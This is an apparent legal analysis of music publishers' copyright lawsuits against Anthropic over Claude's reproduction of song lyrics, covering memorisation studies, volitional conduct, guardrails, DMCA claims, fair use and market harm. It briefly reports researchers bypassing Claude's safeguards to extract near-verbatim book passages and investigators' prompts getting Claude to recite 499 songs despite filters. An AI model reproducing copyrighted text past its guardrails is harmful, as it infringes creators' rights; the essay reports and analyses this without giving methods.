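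Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) then tested commercial models in *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* and recovered long, nearly exact passages of some books, including from a version of Claude released in 2025. The amounts varied widely between models, and the researchers had to bypass Claude's safeguards first. This suggests that a model can retain a text even when safeguards keep it out of the model's answers.

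Lyrics are probably easier to memorise than novels. They are short and repetitive, and many websites carry the same words, so a popular song may appear many times in a model's training data. But neither study measured this for the songs in the lawsuit, and a model's memorisation of Orwell is weak evidence that it has memorised a minor album track.

Anthropic's staff knew about memorisation before the publishers sued. The publishers quote an internal memo from August 2023 saying that models like Claude "memorize A LOT, like a LOT", and testimony by co-founder Benjamin Mann that some content is "worth memorizing". Neither remark, as quoted, mentions lyrics. The remarks make it harder for Anthropic to claim it was surprised that Claude could recite a song, but direct infringement doesn't depend on that.

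### Who makes the copy when a user asks for a song?

Direct infringement depends on who caused the copy. Courts call this requirement volitional conduct, a misleading name because a company can infringe directly without meaning to. If a company only runs a system and somebody else uses it to make a copy, that person is the direct infringer.

The Ninth Circuit applied the rule in *Perfect 10 v. Giganews* (2017). Giganews ran servers for Usenet, an old network of online discussion groups, where subscribers had posted Perfect 10's photographs. The servers stored the photographs and sent them to other subscribers on request. The court held that Giganews was not directly liable because its servers had merely responded to what users did.

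In *VHT v. Zillow* (2019), the same court dealt with photographs on a property website. Estate agents and others supplied pictures of homes through automatic feeds, and the court held that showing these on the listing pages did not make Zillow a direct infringer. Zillow was liable, however, for 3,921 photographs that its staff had selected and tagged so that visitors could search them in a section on home design. The decision gives a plaintiff three ways to prove volitional conduct. The defendant may have:

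- exercised control over the copying, beyond the general operation of its service;
- "selected any material for upload, download, transmission, or storage";
- instigated the copying, storage or distribution.

Suppose a user asks Claude for the words of "White Christmas", one of the songs in the dispute. The user chooses the song, and nobody at Anthropic sees the request before Claude answers. On those facts, Anthropic resembles Giganews and the cable company in *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), which Anthropic cited in its 2024 brief. There, the federal appeals court in New York held that a customer who pressed "record" on a remote video recorder made the copy, not the company that housed the machine.

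But Giganews's subscribers supplied the infringing pictures themselves, while Anthropic, not the user, gathered the text from which Claude learned "White Christmas". The publishers say this was the kind of selection *Zillow* describes, and that Anthropic instigated the distribution by building a model that delivers lyrics. They also rely on *Atari v. Redbubble* (2021), about a marketplace for products printed with users' designs. The judge in that case, in San Francisco's federal district, reasoned that automatic steps are still volitional if the company designed its software to perform them for its own profit. Anthropic can reply that this reasoning would make almost any online service a direct infringer, which is hard to reconcile with *Giganews*.

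The argument about selection is more difficult because Zillow's staff picked out particular photographs, while Anthropic chose huge collections of web pages and says it never looked for lyrics. Choosing text for training is also a separate act from sending a song to a user months later. The publishers' evidence that comes closest to what Zillow's staff did is a set of conversations that Anthropic published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, in which human reviewers compared Claude's answers. Some prompts asked for lyrics to the songs in the lawsuit, and the publishers say reviewers "chose" the answers with accurate lyrics and rejected inaccurate ones. If Anthropic trained its commercial models on those ratings, people working for it taught Claude to prefer accurate lyrics for particular songs. The publishers would still have to connect the ratings to the answers that later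 users received.

Anthropic's theory works less well if the user never asked for the song. Someone who wants a new song about a subject and gets an existing one instead did not choose that song and may not recognise the words. The publishers argue that treating this person as the direct infringer would punish users for infringements "they never requested and could not control". That seems right, so the judge could reach different answers for different requests. She has complained that she can't get clear answers about the categories of output in dispute, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

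The publishers' other argument is that, by using guardrails to decide which answers to block, Anthropic shows that it controls what Claude produces and so acts with volition (PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026)). *Zillow* is a difficult case for this argument because Zillow's software also had rules for choosing between photographs, partly according to how long Zillow could use them. The court treated those rules as a way of protecting copyright, not as a reason to hold Zillow directly liable. Unlike the publishers' claim about selection, this argument would also put a developer that filters lyrics in a worse position than one that doesn't.

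The parties also disagree about the investigators. In 2024 Anthropic described the publishers' prompts as "attacks" and argued that the publishers themselves had supplied the volitional conduct. A plain request for a song's lyrics is hardly an attack, but Anthropic's legal argument does not depend on calling it one. The publishers answer that a defendant who gives copies to a plaintiff's agent infringes just as if it had given them to anyone else. They cite rulings by federal trial judges in Los Angeles, including one about an investigator who watched the plaintiffs' films through a streaming device.

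Whether those rulings help depends on who makes the copy. If the person who types the prompt makes it, the investigators copied the songs with the owners' permission and no one infringed. If Anthropic makes it, who asked shouldn't matter much, since the publishers hired the investigators to collect evidence, not to license Anthropic. Judge Lee therefore can't decide whether the test outputs infringe until she has resolved the volition issue, and the 499-song result helps the publishers far more if she rules their way on it.

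*Bell v. Wilmott Storage Services* (2021) may also help the publishers on one of the rights they assert, the right to display a work publicly. The Ninth Circuit held that a website displayed a photograph to the public even though visitors needed the photograph's exact address or a special image search to find it. The publishers can argue that Claude likewise made lyrics available to anyone who asked. One difference is that Wilmott's server stored a finished image file, whereas Claude generates a new answer each time.

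### When Anthropic added guardrails, and whether they work

Anthropic wrote in January 2024 that it had "always had guardrails in place" to try to prevent Claude from producing copyrighted material, and that it had added more since the complaint. It said that if lyrics had got through earlier, that was a bug and not a feature. According to PayAuthors' summary of their motion, the publishers now say that Anthropic added copyright guardrails only after they sued.

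The publishers' amended complaint of April 2025 complicates this position. It alleged that Anthropic already had some guardrails before the lawsuit, and had adopted them because it had detected specific infringements. The US District Court for the Northern District of California relied partly on that allegation when it allowed the contributory claim to proceed in October 2025, because the allegation suggested that Anthropic knew what users were doing. The publishers' two positions are consistent if Anthropic's early measures were limited or general and those aimed specifically at copyright came later. That would also fit much of Anthropic's account. The parties still dispute how much the early measures did about lyrics, though the 499-song test suggests they did little.

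The evidence about later versions is more favourable to Anthropic. Its expert calls the current guardrails "extremely effective". The publishers reply that Claude still produced lyrics after they sued, including those of "American Girl", "Dog Days Are Over" and "White Christmas". Both can be true, because a filter that stops nearly every attempt will still miss some. A lapse soon after October 2023 is also weak evidence about the system Anthropic uses now.

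In August 2026, Anthropic argued that the complaint in the publishers' second lawsuit, over roughly 21,000 works, "lacks even a single example of any allegedly infringing output", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* (2026). The publishers maintain that Claude continues to reproduce their lyrics. They had a strong reason to include a new example if they could easily get one, so its absence is some evidence that the guardrails work, though much weaker evidence than a direct test would provide. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that on 4 November Judge Lee dismissed claims in that suit but allowed the publishers to amend them.

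The publishers have also treated the guardrails as worth having. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2024), noted in a declaration that the publishers asked the court to make the company keep them. But even perfect guardrails would not undo copies that Claude made in 2023. The guardrails affect whether the infringement is continuing and whether the publishers need a court order to stop it.

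Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in an April 2024 interview that "everyone agrees the models shouldn't be verbatim outputting copyrighted content". At his deposition, he said the reason was that "it's against the law to do so". The publishers accuse Claude of doing this, and they quote both remarks to argue that Anthropic has no fair use defence for lyrics in Claude's answers.

The remarks are damaging, but they prove less than the publishers suggest. An executive's view of the law doesn't bind a judge, and Amodei's statement is too broad to be accurate, since quoting a few lines in a review can be lawful. He was also speaking about what models should produce, not about who is legally responsible when a user gets a lyric out of one, which is the issue Anthropic mainly relies on to defend the outputs. The statements are consistent with Anthropic's claim that it never wanted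 Claude to recite songs, but they make it hard for the company to argue that reciting them in full is harmless.

### Why the publishers dropped two claims

If users are the direct infringers, the usual way to hold the company behind the system responsible is through secondary liability, and the publishers have given that up. On 19 April 2026 they told Anthropic that they would not pursue their claims of contributory and vicarious infringement, and asked it to agree to a dismissal. Anthropic had not agreed by the next day, when its own motion was due, and the publishers filed Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Notice of Voluntary Dismissal of Counts II and III with Prejudice* (2026), offering to give up the claims permanently ("with prejudice"). If Anthropic kept refusing, they planned to ask Judge Lee for permission to remove the claims from their complaint.

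The notice gives no reason for the change. One possible reason is *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, which the Supreme Court had decided on 25 March. Record companies and music publishers had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers it knew were pirating music. The Court held that a provider is liable for contributory infringement only if it intends people to use its service to infringe, and that knowing they do so is not enough. A plaintiff can prove intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it.

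This badly weakened the publishers' contributory claim. Judge Lee had let it go ahead under an older Ninth Circuit test, which required only that a company knew of particular infringements and failed to take simple measures against them. After *Cox*, the publishers would have had to prove that Anthropic intended users to infringe or built Claude for that purpose. Claude has many lawful uses, and its guardrails suggest that Anthropic wanted to prevent infringement, at least after it added them.

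*Cox* explains the timing less well. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *On same day Anthropic's summary judgment motion is due* (2026) gives the decision only as a possible reason and notes that it was nearly four weeks old by then. *Cox* also explains the contributory claim better than the vicarious one, because the Supreme Court did not decide the vicarious liability part of the dispute between Sony and Cox. Vicarious liability depends on whether a company could have stopped the infringement and profited directly from it.

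The publishers also dropped their vicarious claim in the second suit, which Wieduwilt, in *Music publishers drop vicarious claim against Anthropic after Cox ruling*, attributes to the Supreme Court's decision. Yet in August that suit still contained a contributory claim against Amodei, even though *Cox* restricted contributory liability. This is probably because the second suit accuses people at Anthropic of taking part in downloads from pirate libraries. It is easier to accuse someone of intending infringement when they direct a download than to accuse a company of intending it when customers ask its chatbot for lyrics.

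The publishers may also have had a tactical reason. They gave notice while the two sides were discussing a forthcoming motion in which Anthropic would argue that users make the copies. Both secondary claims require a direct infringer other than Anthropic, most obviously those same users. Plaintiffs can plead alternatives, but the publishers' main position is easier to defend if they aren't also arguing that the users infringed.

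The drawback is that the publishers no longer have a fallback. If Judge Lee accepts Anthropic's volition argument for every kind of output, they will have no infringement claim left in the first suit over Claude's outputs to users. They could still use the outputs as evidence about the purpose and effects of the training, which Anthropic says she must judge as a separate use.

### The copyright-information claim after *Doe v. GitHub*

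The DMCA claim is the only other claim the publishers are still pursuing in the first suit. They allege that Anthropic stripped titles, names and copyright notices from lyrics while preparing its training data, and that it then distributed lyrics through Claude without this information. For either allegation, they must prove that Anthropic intentionally removed the information or knew it was missing, and that it knew or had reason to know this would help or hide infringement. Lawyers call this two-part requirement double scienter.

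In October 2025 Judge Lee thought the publishers had alleged enough, largely because they claimed that Anthropic's founders chose the extraction program that removed more copyright notices. The publishers now need evidence, and a preference for the more thorough program doesn't by itself show that Anthropic was trying to hide anything, since a developer can have an innocent reason for wanting text without footers.

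On 16 September 2026, the Ninth Circuit made the second part of the claim harder to win when it affirmed the dismissal of programmers' claims in *Doe v. GitHub*. The programmers had complained that an AI coding assistant reproduced their code without its licence terms and attribution. Anthropic told Judge Lee about the decision the next day (PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026)). In the BMG case, Anthropic reads the decision to mean that a language model's outputs are new works, from which no one has removed anything. On this view, writing out a song without the songwriter's name counts as omitting the name rather than removing it.

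Unlike the rulings on books and headnotes, this ruling binds Judge Lee. The publishers' best argument for distinguishing it is probably the completeness of the copying, because it is odd to call a word-for-word lyric a new work. But their own evidence weakens their claim that Claude's answers left out information the DMCA protects. To prove copying, they stress that Claude often identified the songs by name, and a song's title is one kind of protected information.

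*GitHub* is less relevant to the alleged removal during training, when Anthropic's software was processing existing web pages rather than producing new text. In the first suit, Anthropic says the publishers have not shown that any removal occurred. In the second, it argues that the law forbids removing copyright information only from a complete copyrighted work, which here would mean the whole composition, words and music, and that the publishers never allege it had one. That argument could be too broad, since it would let anyone strip the credits from a page of lyrics that had no music on it.

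## Judging the purpose of the copying, the kind of work and the amount taken

If Judge Lee finds that Anthropic copied the lyrics, she must decide whether fair use excuses it. The result on the first factor, the purpose of the copying, depends largely on how she describes what Anthropic did, because both sides' descriptions fit the same copies. Anthropic says it used the lyrics to train a general-purpose language model, and the publishers say it used them to train Claude to supply lyrics.

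The factor probably favours Anthropic under its own description of the use. People want lyrics to sing along or enjoy the words, whereas a developer trains a general model to draft letters, explain contracts and write software. Alsup and Chhabria both found such a use highly transformative. The factor probably favours the publishers under their description, because lyrics sites also supply people with the words of songs, and those sites pay for the right to do so.

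### *Warhol v. Goldsmith*

Both sides defend their descriptions with the same Supreme Court decision, *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). In 1981 Lynn Goldsmith photographed the musician Prince. Three years later she licensed the photograph to *Vanity Fair* for $400, so that an artist could base one illustration on it, to be used once. The artist, Andy Warhol, made the illustration and then fifteen more pictures from the photograph. After Prince died in 2016, the magazine's parent company, Condé Nast, paid the Warhol Foundation $10,000 to print one of these, *Orange Prince*, on the cover of a commemorative issue. Goldsmith received no fee and no credit.

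The Foundation argued that Warhol had given the portrait a new meaning by turning a vulnerable-looking young man into an icon. The Court ruled for Goldsmith by seven votes to two. It considered only the first factor and only one act, the 2016 licence to Condé Nast, and gave no opinion on whether Warhol could lawfully make, show or sell the pictures. In that licence, the photograph and the picture had much the same purpose, since both were portraits of Prince that a magazine could use to illustrate a story about him. The Court reasoned that if the new meaning were enough, transformative use would override the owner's exclusive right to license adaptations.

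The Court also said that judges must weigh how much the copy's purpose differs from the original's against the commercial nature of the use. If the two purposes are the same or highly similar and the use is commercial, the first factor will probably go against the copier unless it has some other justification.

The Court used Warhol's paintings of Campbell's soup cans to show how the particular use matters. A soup label advertises soup, while the paintings comment on consumer culture. But the result might be different if the Foundation licensed one of the paintings to a soup business as its logo.

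### Two readings of "the specific use"

The publishers argue that *Warhol* requires Judge Lee to look at what Anthropic did with their lyrics, not with text in general. They say Judges Alsup and Chhabria got this wrong by considering how developers use text as a whole and never examining whether the developers needed the plaintiffs' particular works.

According to PayAuthors' summary of Anthropic's September reply, Anthropic reads *Warhol* to mean that training and outputs are separate uses, and argues that the publishers have wrongly merged them. Alsup divided Anthropic's copies in a similar way in his *Order on Fair Use*.

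Both sides can use *Warhol*. The Court separated the making of *Orange Prince* from a licence that the Foundation granted more than thirty years later, which helps Anthropic because training a model is likewise a separate act from answering a user's question. But the Court also considered only what the Foundation did with one photograph, and did not let the value of Warhol's art as a whole decide the case. The publishers can argue that the value of Claude as a whole should not decide this one either.

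Neither side applies its own reading consistently. Anthropic cites the useful things Claude produces as evidence that the training was transformative. Its lawyer Sonal Mehta did this at the October hearing when she said that training leads to new content, according to EconoTimes. But Anthropic also asks the judge to disregard the lyrics Claude produces, arguing that outputs are a separate use. The publishers count those lyrics but dismiss the code Claude produces.

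Judge Lee could avoid this by treating training on its own, as a process that adjusts a model's weights and shows nothing to the public. Or she could judge training by everything it leads to, and count both the code and the lyrics. The second approach would still leave Anthropic in a fairly good position if lyrics are a small part of what people get from Claude. Complete Music Update's *Universal Music has shot itself in the foot over AI fair use* (2026) says that Claude can recite existing songs but doesn't in the vast majority of cases. It gives no figures, but the claim is very likely right.

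On 21 October the judge appeared open to Anthropic's fair use defence, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. But nine days later, at another hearing, she called the company's fair use arguments "slippery", Law360 reported.

### What lyrics contribute to Claude's other abilities

The publishers say that Anthropic has no evidence linking their lyrics to the uses of Claude it calls transformative. Concord Music Group's examples of these uses are writing computer code, solving equations and interpreting radiology images. In August the publishers wrote that Anthropic could not claim "with a straight face" that it copied "What a Wonderful World" and "American Pie" to train Claude to write code or carry out clinical drug research. They added that "AI technology is not alchemy", in a passage quoted in MLex's *Music publishers say Claude AI does not 'transform'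 copied lyrics* (2026).

Anthropic has the burden of proving fair use, so failing to link the lyrics to Claude's other abilities could hurt its case. But that link is hard for anyone to prove, because every passage slightly changes the same weights, which the model uses for every task. Anthropic probably can't show that "American Pie" made Claude better at programming, and it couldn't show this for most novels or news articles either. If the law required such proof for each work, almost no developer could defend training on a large collection, and the courts in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* would both have ruled the other way.

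The publishers' argument is stronger if it focuses on recitation. If Anthropic had left the 499 songs out of the training data, Claude would almost certainly write code just as well, but it probably couldn't recite those songs. Recitation is therefore the ability that most clearly depends on these lyrics, and the one that competes with lyrics sites.

Anthropic can answer that Claude may do more with a song than recite it, such as recognise a quoted line or explain what the song is about. Rhyme, slang and informal speech are also more common in lyrics than in other writing. That would fit Anthropic's stated purpose for using them, to "help Claude understand human language", which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Seeks Court Victory in AI Copyright Dispute Over Song Lyrics* (2026) quotes from Reuters' report on its motion. MediaPost's *Tech Industry Backs Anthropic In Copyright Battle With Music Publishers*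 reports that technology associations supporting Anthropic argue more generally that developers analyse works for statistical patterns and do not copy them for people to read.

### The evidence of what Anthropic wanted

The publishers say Anthropic's own records show that it wanted Claude to answer requests for lyrics. Music Business Worldwide's *UMG, Concord, and ABKCO file new motion asking judge to rule* (2026) lists their main evidence, including the published set of conversations in which human reviewers preferred accurate lyrics, co-founder Benjamin Mann's testimony that some content is "worth memorizing", and records of Claude giving lyrics to ordinary users.

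The reviewers' choices are the best of this evidence, but they concern only the refinement after the main training. If Anthropic refined Claude on requests for lyrics, the publishers' description fits the copies it made for that stage quite well. It does much less to explain why Anthropic collected billions of web pages. A reviewer choosing the better of two answers will also tend to pick the one with the right words, whether the question is about a song or a chemical formula.

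Even so, the choices make it hard to believe that lyrics had nothing to do with Anthropic's purpose. A company that trains an assistant to answer whatever people ask presumably wants it to answer questions about songs too. Supplying lyrics could have been a small part of that general purpose even if Anthropic never sought them out.

Anthropic says it collected the lyrics along with other web text. MLex's *Anthropic argues using music lyrics to train AI is fair use* (2026) reports that the company used them along with billions of other copyrighted works. In September, according to PayAuthors, Anthropic called lyrics a tiny fraction of the hundreds of billions of words it had gathered and said it had not specifically sought them out. It made the same argument in its response to the publishers' first request for an injunction, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic hits back at music publishers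 in AI copyright lawsuit*.

Anthropic made all of these statements after the lawsuit began, when it had an obvious reason to make them. The publishers therefore stress "contemporaneous evidence", meaning records from the time of the training, in a passage quoted in Complete Music Update's *Claude's AI lyrics cause market dilution, say music publishers*. Such records usually deserve more weight than a later explanation if they are about lyrics, but Mann's remark, as quoted, is not about lyrics.

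Anthropic also argues that reproducing lyrics can't have been the purpose of training, because lyrics are free online and Claude has guardrails against reciting them. This is persuasive about Anthropic's main purpose, since a frontier model costs far more than anyone would spend to build a lyrics site.

The free availability of lyrics online is less persuasive as an argument that supplying them was no part of the purpose. Most of the facts Claude can recall are also free online, and people still ask for them because it is convenient to get everything in one place. The publishers have records, for example, of users who wanted a translation or the chords to a song. Sites such as Genius also pay for licences to the lyrics they show visitors for free.

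*Warhol* limits the value of all this evidence, because a judge has to look at what the copier did with the work and not only at what it intended. Neither Anthropic's explanation nor a careless memo can therefore decide the factor. The model Anthropic built matters more. It does many things, and early versions of it recited all 499 songs when the publishers' investigators asked for them.

### The argument from need

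Jared Kaplan swore in his declaration that Anthropic had "no interest" in the publishers' works specifically and that similar works are "fungible", or interchangeable, for the purposes of the model, Music Business Worldwide reports. In August the publishers used this against the company, arguing that if it has no particular need for their lyrics, it has no justification under *Warhol* for copying them (PayAuthors' summary).

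The argument comes from the Court's discussion of parody in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), in which the rap group 2 Live Crew had copied parts of Roy Orbison's song "Oh, Pretty Woman" to make fun of it. A parodist has to use some of the original, or no one will recognise the target. That justification did not apply to Warhol, because *Orange Prince* did not comment on Goldsmith's photograph. It does not apply to Anthropic either, because training Claude on a song does not comment on the song.

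According to PayAuthors, Anthropic replied in September that it had needed nearly everything on the public web. But it could need the collection as a whole without needing each part, and Claude would hardly be different without 499 songs. Anthropic strengthens that point each time it calls lyrics a tiny fraction of the data. The reply also fits awkwardly with the company's claim that the lyrics were only a by-product, because if it needed nearly everything on the public web, it needed the lyrics too.

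Anthropic can respond that every copyright owner could argue that Claude would manage without their work, and if they all succeeded, there would be little left to train on. The publishers say Anthropic should pay for a licence or leave their lyrics out. Concord Music Group adds that Anthropic itself insists it does not need the lyrics, and quotes Chhabria's remark that it was "ridiculous" to suggest that adverse copyright rulings would stop the technology.

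Anthropic argued earlier in the case that leaving lyrics out of the training data would be complicated because they appear all over the internet, according to TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies*. That is plausible, since people quote songs in reviews, forum posts and fan fiction as well as on lyrics sites. But the difficulty of removing lyrics doesn't show that Anthropic needed to train on them. If Anthropic can recognise lyrics in Claude's answers, it can presumably recognise at least the complete ones in its training data.

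The publishers' argument conflicts with their claim that Anthropic trained Claude on lyrics "precisely" so that it could answer requests for those lyrics, because Kaplan's statement is evidence against that claim. They can avoid the contradiction by arguing in the alternative that Anthropic either wanted the lyrics for the same purpose as a lyrics site, or did not want them and so had no reason to take them.

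The second alternative works only if the law requires a reason for taking each particular work, and *Warhol* does not establish that requirement. The Court recognised that a distinct purpose can itself justify copying, and said that a separate justification matters particularly when the copy and the original have the same or highly similar purposes. If Judge Lee decides that training has a very different purpose from lyrics, the publishers' argument becomes much weaker.

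The Ninth Circuit's search engine cases also suggest that Anthropic does not have to prove it needed each song. Google did not need any particular Perfect 10 photograph to run an image search. The publishers can again reply that thumbnails, unlike Claude's code, lead people to the originals.

### How much the commercial purpose counts

Anthropic's use is clearly commercial. The publishers noted in March that the company was worth at least $380 billion and that its annual revenue was running at nearly $14 billion. Concord Music Group argues that Alsup did not consider commercial purpose when he analysed the training copies under the first factor, and that Chhabria acknowledged Meta's commercial purpose but gave it no weight. If that is a fair reading of the two rulings, Judge Lee has good reason not to rely on them alone, since *Warhol* requires a judge to weigh commercial purpose.

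Weighing the commercial purpose may not change the result. The copiers that won the Ninth Circuit's search engine and software cases were all businesses, and 2 Live Crew sold its parody. In *Campbell*, the Supreme Court rejected the idea that commercial copying is presumptively unfair. A commercial purpose matters most when the two works have similar purposes, so its weight here also depends partly on which description of the use the judge accepts.

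The publishers also suggest that courts should be less willing to find fair use when a defendant has significant assets, because a rich company that doesn't pay does more to discourage songwriters. *Warhol* does not make the defendant's wealth part of the test. A better measure comes from an older Supreme Court decision, *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), which considers whether the copier profits from the work without paying the customary price. Companies that display lyrics usually pay a customary price. The dispute over market harm covers whether one exists for training and whether the publishers have any right to it.

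Anthropic emphasises the public benefit instead. It calls Claude "the kind of new idea" that copyright law encourages, and it argues that owners should not be able to veto such a technology because the law's main purpose is to serve the public, according to PYMNTS. The publishers reply with a passage from *Warhol* in which the Court described an economic incentive to create original works as the goal of copyright. The two statements are compatible, since the law gives authors that incentive in order to benefit the public. But the Court also said that most copying is socially useful and that this alone doesn't make it fair, so Anthropic has to show more than that Claude is useful.

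### Lyrics in Claude's answers

The first factor is much harder for Anthropic if the judge applies it to Claude's outputs. When a user asks for the words of a song and Claude supplies them, it does the same thing as a lyrics site. The closest binding decision is *Leadsinger v. BMG Music Publishing* (2008), about a karaoke microphone that displayed lyrics on a television screen. The Ninth Circuit held that displaying the lyrics was not fair use, although the manufacturer said that the device could help people learn to sing. Anthropic may have a better claim when a student asks what a song means and Claude quotes a few lines to explain it, because that purpose is close to criticism or teaching, which Congress listed in the statute as examples of fair use.

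The answer is less clear for altered and mixed lyrics. Concord Music Group calls them unlicensed commercial remixes and relies on *Dr. Seuss Enterprises v. ComicMix*. In that case, the Ninth Circuit held that a book combining Dr. Seuss's drawings and verse with characters from *Star Trek* was not transformative because it merely repackaged his work without commenting on it.

Judge Lee nevertheless said at the October hearing that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, Law360 reports. To rule that way, she would have to distinguish *ComicMix*, perhaps because a particular answer mocks the song or takes very little of it.

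If Claude writes a new lyric that copies no one's protected wording, the lyric infringes nothing, so Anthropic doesn't need fair use to defend it. The publishers use such lyrics as evidence about the purpose of the training. Their example is an advertiser who gets a jingle from Claude instead of paying a songwriter for one. *Ross* gives the publishers some support, since Ross lost even though its users never saw the headnotes.

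Anthropic answers that fair use is about "substitution, not competition", a phrase Complete Music Update quotes from its brief, and that the test is whether the new use serves the same purpose as the original. The result depends on how broadly the judge defines the purpose of a lyric. Claude's jingle shares that purpose if it is to provide words for songs, but not if it is to let people read or sing "American Pie". Ross also sold one product in one market, whereas writing lyrics is one of many things Claude does.

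### The second and third factors

The second factor, the nature of the work, favours the publishers. In *Leadsinger*, the Ninth Circuit placed song lyrics within the core of copyright protection. Anthropic's best response is that the songwriters had already published the songs, which makes copying them somewhat easier to defend than copying a private manuscript. But this factor rarely decides a case, and Alsup and Chhabria both found that training was fair despite it.

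The Supreme Court held in *Campbell* that the permissible amount of copying depends on its purpose, so copying whole lyrics does not by itself decide the third factor. In *Kelly v. Arriba Soft*, the Ninth Circuit let a search engine copy whole photographs because partial copies would have been much less useful for recognising the images. Anthropic can make a similar argument about training. A model learns how words follow one another from continuous text, and cutting the last verse off every song would make the data worse without helping the publishers much.

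Alsup accepted that argument for books. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), he found the copying reasonably necessary because everyone agreed that Anthropic needed billions of words to train a model. He also held that what matters is how much of the work the copier makes accessible to the public, and the *Bartz* plaintiffs alleged no infringing outputs. The same rule could hurt Anthropic here, because Claude recited the publishers' lyrics to their investigators.

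In two software cases, *Sega v. Accolade* and *Sony v. Connectix*, the Ninth Circuit gave very little weight to the copying of entire programs, but in both cases the finished product contained no infringing material. Judge Lee could still apply those decisions to training if she treats Claude's answers as a separate use. If she judges the training by what Claude produces, she would have less reason to disregard the amount Anthropic took.

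How much of a song Claude can reasonably copy in an answer depends on the request. A translation may need the whole song, while an explanation of its theme needs only a few lines. The publishers cite *Harper & Row* to show that even a small amount can be too much, since a magazine lost that case after copying about 300 words from a manuscript of more than 200,000. The comparison is imperfect because the manuscript was Gerald Ford's unpublished memoir and the magazine printed the passages readers most wanted before the book came out, whereas the lyrics were already public. But the publishers hardly need that precedent when Claude recites a complete song to someone who only wanted the words, because the amount copied is not small.

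## Measuring lost lyric traffic and lost licence fees

Under the fourth factor, Judge Lee must consider how Anthropic's own copying has affected the market for the songs, and how that market would change if such copying became widespread. The publishers can therefore rely on losses that have not happened yet. The market includes licences for adaptations as well as for the lyrics themselves.

In *Campbell*, the Supreme Court explained that a parody can reduce demand for a song without causing any harm that copyright law recognises. The relevant harm comes from a copy taking the original's place. The Court thought this likely when a commercial copy merely duplicates the original, but it refused to presume harm from other commercial uses. This reasoning helps the publishers more with lyrics Claude recites in full than with the training copies, which nobody reads.

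Anthropic has the burden of proof on market harm. In *ComicMix*, the Ninth Circuit held that the trial judge was wrong to require Dr. Seuss's company to prove that it would lose money. The same court ruled in *McGucken v. Pub Ocean* (2022), a case about photographs of a temporary lake in Death Valley, that a copyright owner can defeat fair use by showing that the use would hurt the potential market if it became widespread. The publishers therefore don't need a cancelled contract as evidence of market harm.

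The publishers still need some evidence. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, reads *Kadrey* as requiring plaintiffs to show both that a market for training data exists and that the developer harmed it. That reading is hard to reconcile with *ComicMix* on who has the burden of proof, but it is sound practical advice. If Anthropic offers credible evidence that it did no harm and the publishers have nothing to contradict it, they could lose the point without a trial.

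### How a lyric lookup earns money

The publishers license lyrics directly to Genius, Spotify, Apple Music, Facebook and YouTube. The databases LyricFind and Musixmatch sublicense the lyrics to Google, Lyrics.com and others. Concord Music Group says that people use these services to look up songs, identify a song from a remembered line and find translations, and that Claude has done all three with the publishers' lyrics.

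Suppose someone searches Google for the words of "What a Wonderful World". Google can show them on its results page under a sublicence from one of the databases. Google pays the database, the database pays the publisher, and the publisher passes a share to the songwriters. If the person clicks through to Genius instead, Genius shows the words under its own licence. If the person asks Claude and it recites the song, they get the same words, but Anthropic pays no one.

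The publisher's loss depends on the contract. If the licensee pays per view or shares its advertising income, the publisher immediately loses a tiny sum. If the licensee pays a fixed fee, the publisher loses nothing until the contract comes up for renewal, when a site with fewer visitors may offer less. The publisher loses nothing under either contract if the person would otherwise have used an unlicensed site or not looked up the lyrics.

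The total loss is therefore roughly the product of three numbers: how many times Claude supplied a lyric, the share of those users who would otherwise have gone to a licensed source, and the average fee for a lookup. The first could be estimated from Claude's conversation records and the third from the publishers' contracts, but the second would need a survey or an experiment. The publishers don't estimate any of the three in the part of their March motion about lost lookups.

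Translations could matter more than plain lookups in the long run. Hypebot's guest article *Lyrics Show How AI Can Grow Music Revenue Without Replacing People* (2026) argues that AI-assisted transcription and translation can increase lyric royalties. If that is right, a chatbot that translates songs without a licence could take income that the industry is only beginning to earn, and past sales figures would not show the loss.

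### The publishers' evidence of harm

In March 2025, Judge Lee found no evidence that training Claude on lyrics had reduced the fees paid by lyric sites and databases. She wrote that these businesses "provide entirely different services and do not compete with Claude" (quoted by Barry Sookman). The publishers now argue that Claude competes directly with licensed sources. Her finding weakens their argument less than it may seem to, because she considered only the effects of training, not the lyrics that Claude recites on request.

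The publishers say Anthropic has denied them their usual fees, eroded the value of their songs and threatened their income from existing licensees. They say that if other companies did the same, it would destroy their ability to license lyrics and could put some licensees out of business. But in their argument on this point, they name no licensee that has cancelled, paid less or lost visitors because of Claude, the same gap Judge Lee identified in 2025.

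The prediction of future losses is more convincing than the claim about existing ones. If every popular chatbot recited any song for free, fewer people would visit lyric sites, and the sites would have less reason to pay for licences. But the prediction depends on which conduct the judge assumes will become widespread. Lyric sites could suffer serious damage if chatbots answered as Claude did when the publishers' investigators tested it, but they would lose very little to chatbots that trained on lyrics and blocked nearly every attempt to retrieve them, however many there were.

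Anthropic has an obvious interest in the second description. The publishers can object that Anthropic shouldn't be able to defend its earlier copying with filters it strengthened after they sued. That objection seems right for the outputs Claude had already produced. But the filters deserve some weight on the question of training, because they show that a developer can train on lyrics without running a lyrics service.

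### What lyric traffic can prove

Anthropic's main evidence is an expert analysis that, according to PayAuthors, found that Claude has not reduced interest in online lyrics. PayAuthors reports the conclusion but not the method or the numbers. The weight the analysis deserves depends on what the expert counted, over what period and compared with what.

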